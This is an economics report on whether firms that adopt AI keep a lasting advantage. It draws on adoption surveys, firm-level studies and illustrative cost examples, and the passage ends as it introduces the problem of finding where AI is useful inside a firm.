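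The Institute estimated that information technology made possible roughly half of the gains from better organisation in general stores. The other half came from management changes such as training staff to work in several departments and watching how busy the cashiers were. Some of the best ideas look inefficient at first, such as Walmart's practice of sometimes sending out part-full pallets because store staff could unpack them much faster. Shoppers' growing taste for more expensive goods, which retailers had done little to cause, also raised measured productivity.

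Online shops took 0.9% of retail sales in 2000 and accounted for less than 0.01 percentage points of the 1.33-point increase in the whole economy's productivity growth rate. Retail banks bought about two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, and their productivity growth slowed. In one survey, about 80% of banks either had seen no improvement in customer profitability from their customer-tracking software or could not tell. A banking executive quoted by the Institute thought one reason was that banks were using the software to take customers from one another in a market that was not growing.

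These figures measure productivity, and the Institute did not calculate how much of Walmart's gain became profit. But Walmart's productivity lead lasted more than a decade, even though competitors could buy all the equipment behind it.

### Do firms that invest in AI pull ahead?

Comparisons between AI adopters and other firms are hard to interpret because strong firms adopt first, and they would probably have grown faster than their rivals anyway. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which covers companies' use of ChatGPT, links adoption to capabilities that firms already had and suggests that the spread of AI may at first widen existing gaps between firms.

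Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, made the most careful attempt to get round this problem. They searched the job histories of 535 million people and 180 million job advertisements for AI skills, and measured how the share of AI specialists changed at American listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share, which is fairly large for the sample, was associated with 19.5% more growth in sales over the eight years (a little over 2% a year), 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value.

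The firms that hired AI specialists had not been growing faster beforehand, and their extra growth appeared two to three years after they invested. Some companies had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI staff. These companies later found specialists easier to hire, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. Using only this difference in access to specialists, the researchers estimated effects of 32% on sales and 36% on market value, which were not statistically different from the simpler results. They controlled for the universities' general ranking and strength in computer science, but companies that recruit there may differ in other ways.

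Babina and colleagues found that costs rose about as fast as sales, with no change in productivity or in the gap between price and cost. The firms became larger without earning more on each dollar of sales. They grew by launching products, and the same increase in AI staff was associated with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents. Their industries also grew, so the firms were not simply taking business from rivals.

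All this happened before ChatGPT. In 2015 a company that wanted AI had to hire scarce specialists, and a competitor that could not hire them had to wait. A competitor can now rent a capable general model within a day. The size of these leads is therefore a poor guide to what a firm gains today from renting AI, though it may still be a fair guide for firms that use AI to build something of their own.

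More recently, the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business reports in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster between 2018 and 2024 for each standard deviation of extra AI investment. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 American companies that hold patents, from 2011 to 2021. They estimate that AI raised adopters' productivity by 8.87% and lowered that of non-adopters by 0.7%. Staying out therefore did much less harm in this sample than in the insurance example, where Birch lost as much as Alder gained.

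Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, followed 510 large companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score the AI disclosures in each company's annual report from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (deep integration into the business). Outside the technology sector, profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a company was running pilots than when it had not adopted AI, and 12.6 points higher once AI was deeply integrated. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. The dip is not statistically significant when the researchers compare companies within the same sector and year, but the later rise remains.

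The average margin in the sample was 12%, so a rise of 12.6 points would double a typical company's profit. That is too much to credit to AI alone, and the estimate depends on only 19 cases outside technology. Yu and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and that companies may adopt AI because they are already doing well.

They found even less in stock prices. Technology companies had market values 13% to 15% higher, relative to their assets, when they used AI than when they did not. Most of that difference disappeared when companies were compared within the same sector and year, so investors seem to have been paying for the sector rather than for the use of AI. Companies outside technology that had deeply integrated AI were worth 23% less, largely because of two companies whose shares had fallen for other reasons. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue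 growth looks different* describes another study, in which public signs of adoption such as job advertisements had no significant link to operating margins and little link to stock performance.

Investors reacted strongly when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. A portfolio that bought the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed earned 5% in two weeks. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024) reports that the gap between the two groups widened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The effect was larger for companies that owned more data.

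Hardly any of these companies had used the technology by then, so the 5% measures expectations about whole workforces and doesn't measure the speed of adoption. Investors would have had no reason to pay more for the shares if they expected competition to pass all the savings to customers, so they evidently expected the companies to keep some, as they had with technology companies in 1999. In a review also called *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that measures of investors' perceptions, AI invention and actual use can lead to different conclusions.

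### What could make a lead last

Experience with AI is probably the hardest thing for a late starter to buy. The Smith School attributes its productivity result to knowledge that builds up over years in a firm's own systems, data and ways of working. Costa and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, argue that once everybody has access to AI, the advantage moves to firms whose employees use it well, but they do not test their framework. Employees can take some of their knowledge to other firms, however. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that AI specialists who change employers bring two to three times as much productivity gain to the new firm as other technology staff do. In Nordhaus's terms, such hiring raises λ.

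Data from use works in a similar way. If Alder's system learns from each disputed claim, a three-year lead gives it three years of decisions that Birch doesn't have. Those decisions matter less if the system learns less from the thousandth dispute than from the first, because Birch then needs only enough claims to reach the point where additional ones stop helping.

A company can also use a temporary lead to win customers and keep them after the lead ends. Suppose again that customers of every insurer would pay $6 a year to avoid the trouble of switching. While Alder is ahead, Birch can't charge less than $100 without losing money, so Alder can attract Birch's customers at just under $94 and still make nearly $4 on each. When everyone's cost has fallen to $90, Alder can charge those customers $96. If it won 200,000 of them, it would make $1.2 million a year above its costs, unless Birch was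 willing to sell at a loss to get them back.

Size also helps, since a large firm can spread the cost of a new system over more sales. Babina and colleagues found that AI investment raised growth much more at companies that were already large. But *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, from the British research centre CITP, found that the effect of AI staff on sales tapers off at very large firms. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms* found that companies that patented AI inventions started with lower market shares and then increased them.

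New products avoid part of the problem, because a rival's cost of making the old product does not limit what a firm can charge for a new one. Alder might use AI to insure small businesses that were previously too expensive to assess. Its profit would last until someone else learned to assess them, which could take longer than copying a claims system. Morse and Nain (2026) also find that companies that build AI into their own inventions, whether products or processes, increase output and profits faster.

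Alder could also keep going first. If each year it found a new way to save $10 a policy, and its rivals copied each one a year later, it would earn about $10 million every year even though no single lead lasted. Walmart did something close to this after 1995. Its rivals improved by 28% in four years, but it was still 41% ahead because it had kept improving too. Alder would have to find most of those savings itself, since a better model from OpenAI or Anthropic becomes available to all five insurers on the same day.

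## Which firms use AI, by sector and size

How long Alder's lead lasts depends partly on how many of its rivals already use AI. The best US count comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. In the first half of November 2025, 17.3% said they had. The share was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that follows the Bureau's releases.

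The Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups. It questions one group every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed once every twelve weeks for a year. The sample excludes farms and businesses without employees. About one firm in ten replies, which gives the Bureau about 20,000 responses in each two-week round.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.2% of firms expect to use AI within six months, the latest figure from a Goldman Sachs tracker. Such forecasts used to be too high. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. More recent forecasts have been about right or too low. TechInformed (2026) describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of firms expected at the end of 2025 to be using AI by the following spring, and just over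 21% were. By autumn 2026, actual use was 2.3 percentage points above the forecast from six months before.

### Use by sector

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives AI use rates for three sectors in early May 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds professional services and manufacturing at the end of 2025. The manufacturing rate is calculated from Allen's statement that it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, when the Bureau changed its question. Because AI use rose everywhere during the year, the table compares each sector's rate with the national rate at about the same date.

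| Sector | Firms using AI | Date | All US firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (software, publishing, broadcasting, telecoms) | 39.7% | May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% | End of 2025 | about 18% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 | 19.8% |
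| Manufacturing | about 12% | End of 2025 | about 18% |

The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also reports national Census results, lists education among the sectors that use AI most, and agriculture, transport and construction among those that use it least. Wholesale trade is also below the national average.

AI use can vary as much within a sector as between sectors. By late 2026, it was above 60% in both computing and publishing, which are part of the information sector. Nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Gaps of one or two percentage points mean little. Health care's rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% between consecutive surveys in October 2026, although the Bureau also reworded its question between them.

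The information sector's high rate of AI use is weak evidence about established firms, because the sector includes many software companies, some of which sell AI. Finance is a better test because banks and insurers seldom sell AI.

### Use by size

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 by firm size. The table combines those averages with the shares of American firms and jobs from Allen's note.

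| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of US firms | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 21% to 24% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

These rates average about 23% when every firm counts equally and about 34% when firms are weighted by employment. The employment-weighted share gives more than half of the weight to fewer than 1% of firms.

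The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew during 2026. The rate among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. The Census Bureau found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and Goldman Sachs reports that growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

AI use generally rises with firm size, but the smallest firms are an exception. Of firms with one to four employees, 23.3% used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Allen suggests this is partly because young firms tend to be small and are active users of AI. The number of new AI-related businesses also jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

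The rates for large firms are easy to misread because a large firm has more departments that might use AI. If one department out of fifty uses it, the whole company counts as a user. A two-person design studio that does all its drafts with AI counts the same, though AI has changed far more of its work.

### How far AI reaches inside a firm

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer questionnaire, covering 15 business functions, that the Census Bureau attached to its survey from November 2025. About 117,000 businesses replied. In this period, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was between 50% and 60%, or between 60% and 70% weighted by employment.

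Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing were the least common, so firms mostly used AI for office work rather than in factories or warehouses.

British firms show a similar pattern. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common uses among businesses that used AI or planned to were marketing (72%), administration (72%) and IT (64%). Of those already using it, 80% used it at least weekly, and 84% had a person contribute to or check at least some of the output.

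Bonney and colleagues also report that employees used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, compared with 18% of firms that used it in a business function. Some employees had started using AI without any company decision, and some companies had adopted AI that their employees did not use. Among firms with staff who used generative AI, 85% reported that employees used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

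Two thirds of the AI-using firms said AI only helped employees with tasks they still did. According to the NC Department of Commerce, about 10% had handed a task from an employee to AI, and about 16% had replaced existing software or equipment with it. Some of the money firms pay AI sellers therefore probably comes from spending on older software rather than from wages.

Few firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% of firms said AI had led them to reduce employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had led them to increase it and 95.7% reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), an economist's blog post on the same survey. Two years earlier the figures were 2.6%, 2.8% and 94.6%. A firm that took on more work without hiring would also report no change, so these answers may miss part of AI's effect on jobs.

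Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly, and invested more in adapting their operations to it, reported better commercial performance. They present this as a correlation, which could arise because strong firms adopt AI first. Firms with broader use and more investment were also more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between employees' own use of AI and job cuts.

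Most firms using AI had not changed how they operate, so in this report's terms they had adopted AI but not integrated it. The few that had made changes mainly developed new workflows or trained existing staff.

### Which companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise

Surveys depend on what one person in a firm knows and remembers. *How Organizations Use AI* avoids this by using OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot that organisations buy and manage for their staff. OpenAI employs three of the paper's five authors and paid the other two, who are academics, as contractors.

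The service's total output, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that a model generates), rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organisations that had joined by June 2025 rose almost fourfold, so about half of the total increase came from these customers. In early 2026, use sped up at the same time for customers that had joined at different times, so the cause was probably something that affected all of them, perhaps better models, and not just each firm's gradual learning. Output is an imperfect measure of work done, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens even if nobody asks more questions.

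The researchers then matched accounts to American listed companies and compared the customers with the rest, using figures for 2024.

| Median company | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $9.9 million |
| Market value | $5.0 billion | $316 million |

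Even within the same broad industry and year, companies in the top quarter by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be customers, and those in the top 5% were 11.3 points more likely. Other things being equal, companies with more buildings and machinery per worker were generally less likely to be customers.

Companies that had invested more per employee in research, software, or overheads such as management and marketing by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were also more likely to become customers. When the researchers left out technology companies and research-heavy sectors, the links with software and overheads were no longer statistically significant.

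AI had spread across many kinds of job in these companies. Six months after an average organisation joined, engineers and other technical staff made up only 11% of its weekly users, while managers and directors made up 24%. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their own firm, and executives sent fewer. Larger companies used the service less per employee.

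These results describe one product, so a bank that gives its staff Claude or Gemini would count as a non-customer. The researchers think such cases could make the differences look smaller than they are. The results also cover only listed companies, which are big by ordinary standards, so they do not show what startups or small private firms do.

### Why published rates range from 20% to almost 90%

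Other surveys find much higher rates. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives at 69% of firms in four countries reported using AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with data from McKinsey and Ramp. McKinsey, a consultancy, asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations, and nearly nine in ten reported regular use. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, tracks which of its business customers pay for an AI product each month. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) also features the Ramp index.

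Allen discusses two more surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI at work, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty questions senior executives.

| Source | Rate | Who or what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | 25% | Firms, each counted once |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | 32% | The same question, employment-weighted |
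| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | Workers who use generative AI at work |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 78% | Employment-weighted firms, according to executives |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% | People whose organisations use AI regularly |

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", to exclude minor uses such as drafting emails. About 10% of firms said yes in October 2025. The following month the Bureau asked about use in any business function instead, and 17.3% said yes. The rate rose by about half in professional services and more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Many manufacturers evidently used AI in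 their offices but not in production.

Joining the old and new figures into one line would show a surge that never happened. The old question could also mislead on its own. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use by large companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. A year later, under the broader question, their use was about 40%.

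The Bureau reworded the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in official use. The new version includes a note that the term used to be AI. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

Weighting is another cause of the disagreement, and Allen thinks that differences in samples and in what each survey counts probably explain most of it. About 90% of the firms that answer the Census survey have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the executives' survey. In late 2025, AI use was 18% in the Census survey and 78% in the executives' survey. Weighting the Census firms by their number of workers raises 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 points unexplained.

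Several other differences probably contribute. The person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI, and 10% to 11% answered "do not know". Even if all of those firms used AI, the rate for late 2025 would have been only about 29%. Respondents who remember the older, narrower question may still think minor uses don't count. Senior executives are under pressure to show their companies are using AI, and some may overstate that use.

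The Census survey probably misses some use. In Bonney and colleagues' figures, the firms whose employees used AI for their tasks accounted for 41% of employment. In the population survey, 41% of workers said they personally used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone in those firms used it, which is unlikely. The surveys cover slightly different workers (only the second includes government staff, for example), but that can hardly explain the whole discrepancy.

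The Ramp and McKinsey samples don't represent ordinary firms. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, though they record payments and so don't depend on anyone's memory. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, and the population survey for the share of workers. He treats the executives' figure of 78% as an upper limit on how many people work where AI tools are available. The employment-weighted Census figure is the most useful for estimating how many rivals an adopter faces, since Alder loses customers mainly to other large insurers, not to two-person agencies.

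### Why some sectors use more

Much of the pattern comes from the kind of work firms do. Current AI is best at text and code, and employees mostly use it to write, search and analyse documents. These tasks fill far more of the day for lawyers, accountants and underwriters than for roofers. Coding with generative AI is rare in most sectors, but employees do it at 34% of the information firms that use the technology and 24% of those in professional services.

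Labour costs support the same conclusion. Of the service industries that Allen compares, finance and professional services produce the most per employee, so an hour saved there is usually worth more than an hour saved in a shop.

Physical work limits AI use but doesn't rule it out. About 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, up 14.5 points in a year, compared with 63% in finance and 62% in professional services. Manufacturers also employ people in desk jobs, such as buyers, engineers and accountants. The contrast between doctors' offices and nursing homes fits this explanation, since both provide health care but nursing homes depend more on hands-on care.

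A firm's existing systems and data also affect whether it uses AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, argues that each technology a firm adopts makes the next one easier to adopt. He used American job advertisements to compare firms that faced different amounts of pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic, depending on how much their competitors for staff offered it. When that pressure raised the remote share of a firm's advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021–22, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 rose by 0.4 percentage points. Firms that went remote had invested in cloud systems, data and security, and had hired more technical and managerial staff. The effect was strongest in sectors that depend on information and decisions, such as finance and business services. Job advertisements show only what a firm formally asks for, so the study misses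 employees who use AI on their own initiative.

Banks, insurers and clinics use AI at or above the average rate, even though they are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. Regulation probably affects which tasks firms use AI for more than whether they use it at all. A bank can use a model to draft an advertisement long before it lets the model refuse someone a loan. None of these surveys measures the effect of regulation directly.

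More than half of American firms have no plans to use AI, and the reason they give most often is that it doesn't apply to their business. The second most common reason is that they don't know enough about what it can do. Some firms that say AI doesn't apply to them are right, but others may not have looked into it, and readers can't tell which from a survey.

### Who is placed to gain

Large firms in finance and professional services are well placed to create value with AI because they have the most work it can do, and usually the systems and staff to use it. Whether they will keep that value is less clear, because their rivals are adopting AI too. More than half of the very large firms in these sectors already use it, so a bank that rents a model is only catching up with its competitors, and customers will probably receive much of the saving.

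Fewer firms use AI in retail and manufacturing, so an adopter there has fewer imitators. A retailer that finds a valuable use might stay ahead for years, as Walmart did with barcodes and distribution centres. But use can also be low because there is little to gain, so the opportunity exists only where rivals have overlooked a valuable use.

The Census Bureau's published tables sort firms by size, sector and place but not by age, so they are little help in comparing old firms with new ones. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use among younger firms, whereas the ChatGPT Enterprise records show that the biggest listed companies bought first. Both can be true, since a startup and a large bank can both be ahead of the ordinary mid-sized business.

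Deep use of AI is much rarer than simple use. Yu and colleagues judged that 11% of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index had built AI deeply into their business in 2025, and that another 10% used it to produce their goods or services. The two groups together made up 5% in 2022. Technology companies were well ahead of the rest. Most of Alder's largest rivals probably use AI somewhere already, but far fewer will have reorganised claims handling around it, which is harder to copy than buying an AI subscription.

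## From faster tasks to better company results

An insurer that reorganises claims handling around AI gains an advantage only if the faster work improves its financial results. When a clerk finishes a letter in half the time, the company earns nothing extra until it finds a use for the saved time and gets any extra work checked, approved and sold. It also has to pay for the change, and may have to cut its prices when rivals catch up.

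### Where the gain leaks out

Suppose Alder employs 100 claims handlers at $80,000 a year each, or $8 million. They spend 40% of their day on letters and file summaries. An AI system that halves the time these tasks take frees a fifth of the handlers' hours. Alder pays $1.6 million a year for those hours.

Alder can't settle more claims than its customers make, so it saves money only if it needs fewer handlers or has other useful work for them. But the freed time comes in pieces of ten or fifteen minutes, spread over 100 people. Some use it to write longer letters or catch up on email. Alder leaves ten posts empty as people retire, which saves $800,000 a year, half of what it paid for the freed time.

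Drafts arrive faster than supervisors can read them, so Alder hires two more supervisors at $100,000 each. Subscriptions, connections to older software and training cost another $300,000 a year. That leaves $300,000, which competition forces Alder to pass on to policyholders once other insurers have made the same saving.

| Step | Change | Yearly gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers write letters and summaries faster | | $1.6 million |
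| Half of the freed time finds no use | −$0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Two more supervisors check the drafts | −$0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Alder pays for software and training | −$0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Rivals catch up and premiums fall | −$0.3 million | Nothing |

These amounts are invented, and a real insurer could do much better. If the system also spotted inflated repair bills, Alder would pay out less without having to find a use for the staff time saved. The seller collects its subscription from the first month, before Alder makes any profit from the system and whether or not it ever does.

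### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

Researchers know most about the first step, the effect of AI on a single task. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports one of the strongest experiments inside an established firm, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the experiment, 791 professionals spent a full working day on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals, and the best would go before the heads of the business units, so participants had good reason to try.

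People who worked alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of two-person teams without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while those who used it produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. People who used AI also reported more positive feelings about the work.

Because access to AI was assigned at random, the tool very probably caused the improvement. But the result is a better proposal after one day's work, and Procter & Gamble earns nothing from it until somebody picks the idea, tests it, manufactures the product and persuades shops to stock it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated and did little for their accuracy in choosing among them. The company may therefore end up with better proposals but the same few managers to sort them. Likewise, one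 person with AI can do the work of a pair, but that helps the company only if the second person has other useful work to do.

### More code, but not as many products

Software companies record every change to their code, so researchers can follow a productivity gain from one stage of the work to the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of code changes each engineer got approved per month. The company paid for AI coding tools with no spending limit. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written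 by AI.

The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order to use AI had almost no immediate effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be because the most productive people used the tools more.

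He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that a developer's own use of AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models may have caused some of it, but the data can't show how much, so in total AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level.

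The next stage was review, in which another developer reads a change before it goes into the product. The number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of changes that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became less thorough, leaving written comments on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

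Quality did not suddenly drop. Developers reversed changes no more often than before and did not spend more of their effort on repairs just after an AI-written change. But these figures would not show a weakness that appears years later, or code that nobody on the staff understands any more. Alder could not always do the same, because a software company may let one program approve another's work, but an insurer that rejects a claim needs somebody who can defend the decision.

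The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code the company had started since 2022, and by 12% in older parts, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer code used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. This company's oldest code dates only from 2012, while many banks and insurers run on much older programs and may gain less from the same tools.

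Spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per change. That is small compared with a developer's pay, but it grew about twentyfold while the number of changes per developer grew 1.7-fold. Sellers of AI received this revenue whether or not the company's own sales grew. The study by He and colleagues did not measure the company's sales.

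In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the chain further, using data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

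| Stage of the work | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before, and AI has speeded up some stages much more than others. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 means with great difficulty. A simple version of their model gives the two inputs equal weight:

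output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage. Both start at 1, and the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X rises tenfold, output rises by just under 26%, and no amount of additional code can raise the gain past 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the human stage limits output under any weights.

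The gains from faster work also depend on whether customers use what is produced. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose somewhat in Google's Play Store, and hardly changed on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. The data do not show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which matters for established firms because a better internal claims program doesn't need to find an audience in an app store.

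### The productivity J-curve

The software company took ten months to reach its target and had to change how it reviewed code. Reorganising a factory costs more. In a hypothetical furniture factory, 100 workers each make 1,000 chairs a year. The factory installs an AI system to plan production and inspect the chairs. In the first year, ten workers leave the line to label photographs of faulty chairs, rewrite procedures and learn the system, and stoppages slow the other 90.

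| Year | Workers off the line | Chairs per worker on the line | Chairs per worker overall | Total gain or loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 10 | 950 | 855 | −14,500 chairs |
| 2 | 5 | 1,050 | 998 | −14,750 chairs |
| 3 | 2 | 1,150 | 1,127 | −2,050 chairs |
| 4 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,176 | +15,550 chairs |

Measured productivity first falls and then rises above its old level, in a J-shaped curve. An owner who judged the project after two years would cancel it, and one who ran out of money in the second year would miss the gain.

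Part of the dip comes from how output is measured. The factory's figures count only chairs, but the ten workers who left the line produced a trained system and a set of procedures. Their absence reduced output by 10,000 chairs in the first year. Stoppages accounted for the other 4,500, which were a real loss. Economists who study the J-curve disagree about how much of it reflects investment that the statistics leave out and how much reflects disruption.

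American factories show both the dip and the recovery. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected with the Census Bureau on AI in manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. This was before ChatGPT, when AI meant systems such as cameras that check products for faults or software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance. By 2021, about 23% of plants used some form of it.

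Plants were 1.33% less productive for each standard deviation of extra AI use, after allowing for their size, equipment, management and other technology. Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital used. Better-run businesses tend to use more AI, which would hide some of the harm, so the researchers also followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017. Those that took up more AI became about 2% less productive than they had been.

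A third method found a much larger loss, but only for the roughly 3% of plants whose AI adoption depended on whether the manager saw a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. For these plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44%. They had less digital information than the average plant, so their AI systems had less to learn from. McElheran and colleagues don't treat the figure as typical, and it depends on the assumption that a shortage of AI expertise affects productivity only through AI adoption. The direction of all three results is more reliable than their size.

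The disruption was visible in the plants that adopted AI, which held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues therefore conclude that the losses were mostly real and not only a result of gaps in the statistics.

Firms that used AI in 2017 later grew faster in sales, jobs and productivity. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher added 0.8% to their workforce by 2021, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5%. These figures leave out firms that had closed by then, so the average adopter did worse than they suggest. The data also don't show in which year the gains overtook the losses.

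Plants at least 25 years old accounted for most or all of the productivity losses, while younger plants did better. When old plants brought in AI, many dropped useful management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that this change explains about half of the old plants' losses. An established manufacturer that kept these routines while installing AI might avoid much of the loss.

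Other results favour large established firms. In companies with several plants, the plants without AI had about 40% higher labour productivity when their sister plants used it. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss and deserves the same caution. A company with one factory can't spread what it learns in this way. Strategy also mattered, since adopters trying to enter new markets or launch new products lost less at first than others.

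Companies can rent a chatbot without moving any machinery, so most users of generative AI should see a smaller dip than these factories did, at least while they keep working the same way. Deeper changes to how Alder works could set it apart from its rivals, but they would probably bring some of the same disruption.

### Finding out where AI is useful

A firm can also lose most of the gain by putting AI in the wrong place. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a particular firm. They tested its importance in a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups around the world.

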